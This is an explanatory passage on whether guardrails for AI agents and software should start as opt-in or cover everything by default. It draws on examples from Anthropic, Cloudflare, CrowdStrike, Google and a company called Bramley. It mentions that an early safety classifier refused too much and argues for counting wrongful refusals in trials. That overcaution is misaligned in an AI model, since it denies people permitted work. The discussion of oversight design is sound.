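Opt-in is better for a control that nobody has tested on the work it will check. Anthropic's prototype from early 2025 would have been a poor candidate for default coverage because it refused too much and cost too much to run. The system its researchers tested at the end of that year is a much better candidate. An organisation can find out when a control is ready for default coverage by trying it on a few systems and counting the wrongful refusals.

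The choice of systems for a trial matters because the teams that volunteer may be those that expect the least trouble. Cloudflare has a related problem because it tries changes to its system for running customers' programs on free customers first. This protects paying customers, but a fault in a feature that only they use could go unnoticed in the first stage. A better trial would include a few systems of each important kind, with a person ready to switch the control off.

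A control may also be useful for only a small part of an organisation. Bramley, for example, has no reason to run a filter for medical records on its delivery agents. It can exclude them without relying on opt-in, using a rule that applies the filter to every agent with access to medical records, including any added later.

Some customers may need to decide when to accept a change, since a supplier can't test every combination of software they run. CrowdStrike now lets its customers choose where and when to install updates like the one that caused its outage. A hospital could try an update on spare machines before installing it in an operating theatre. But a customer who keeps postponing updates will lack protection against newer attacks, so the choice works best with a deadline.

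Google's remedies combine opt-in changes with default coverage. Changes to its critical software will start switched off, and engineers will turn them on gradually, while Service Control still checks every request. A company can try out a new guardrail in the same way if it sets a date to extend the trial to everything or end it. Otherwise the trial becomes ordinary opt-in coverage, and many of the agents the company meant to add later may never get the guardrail.
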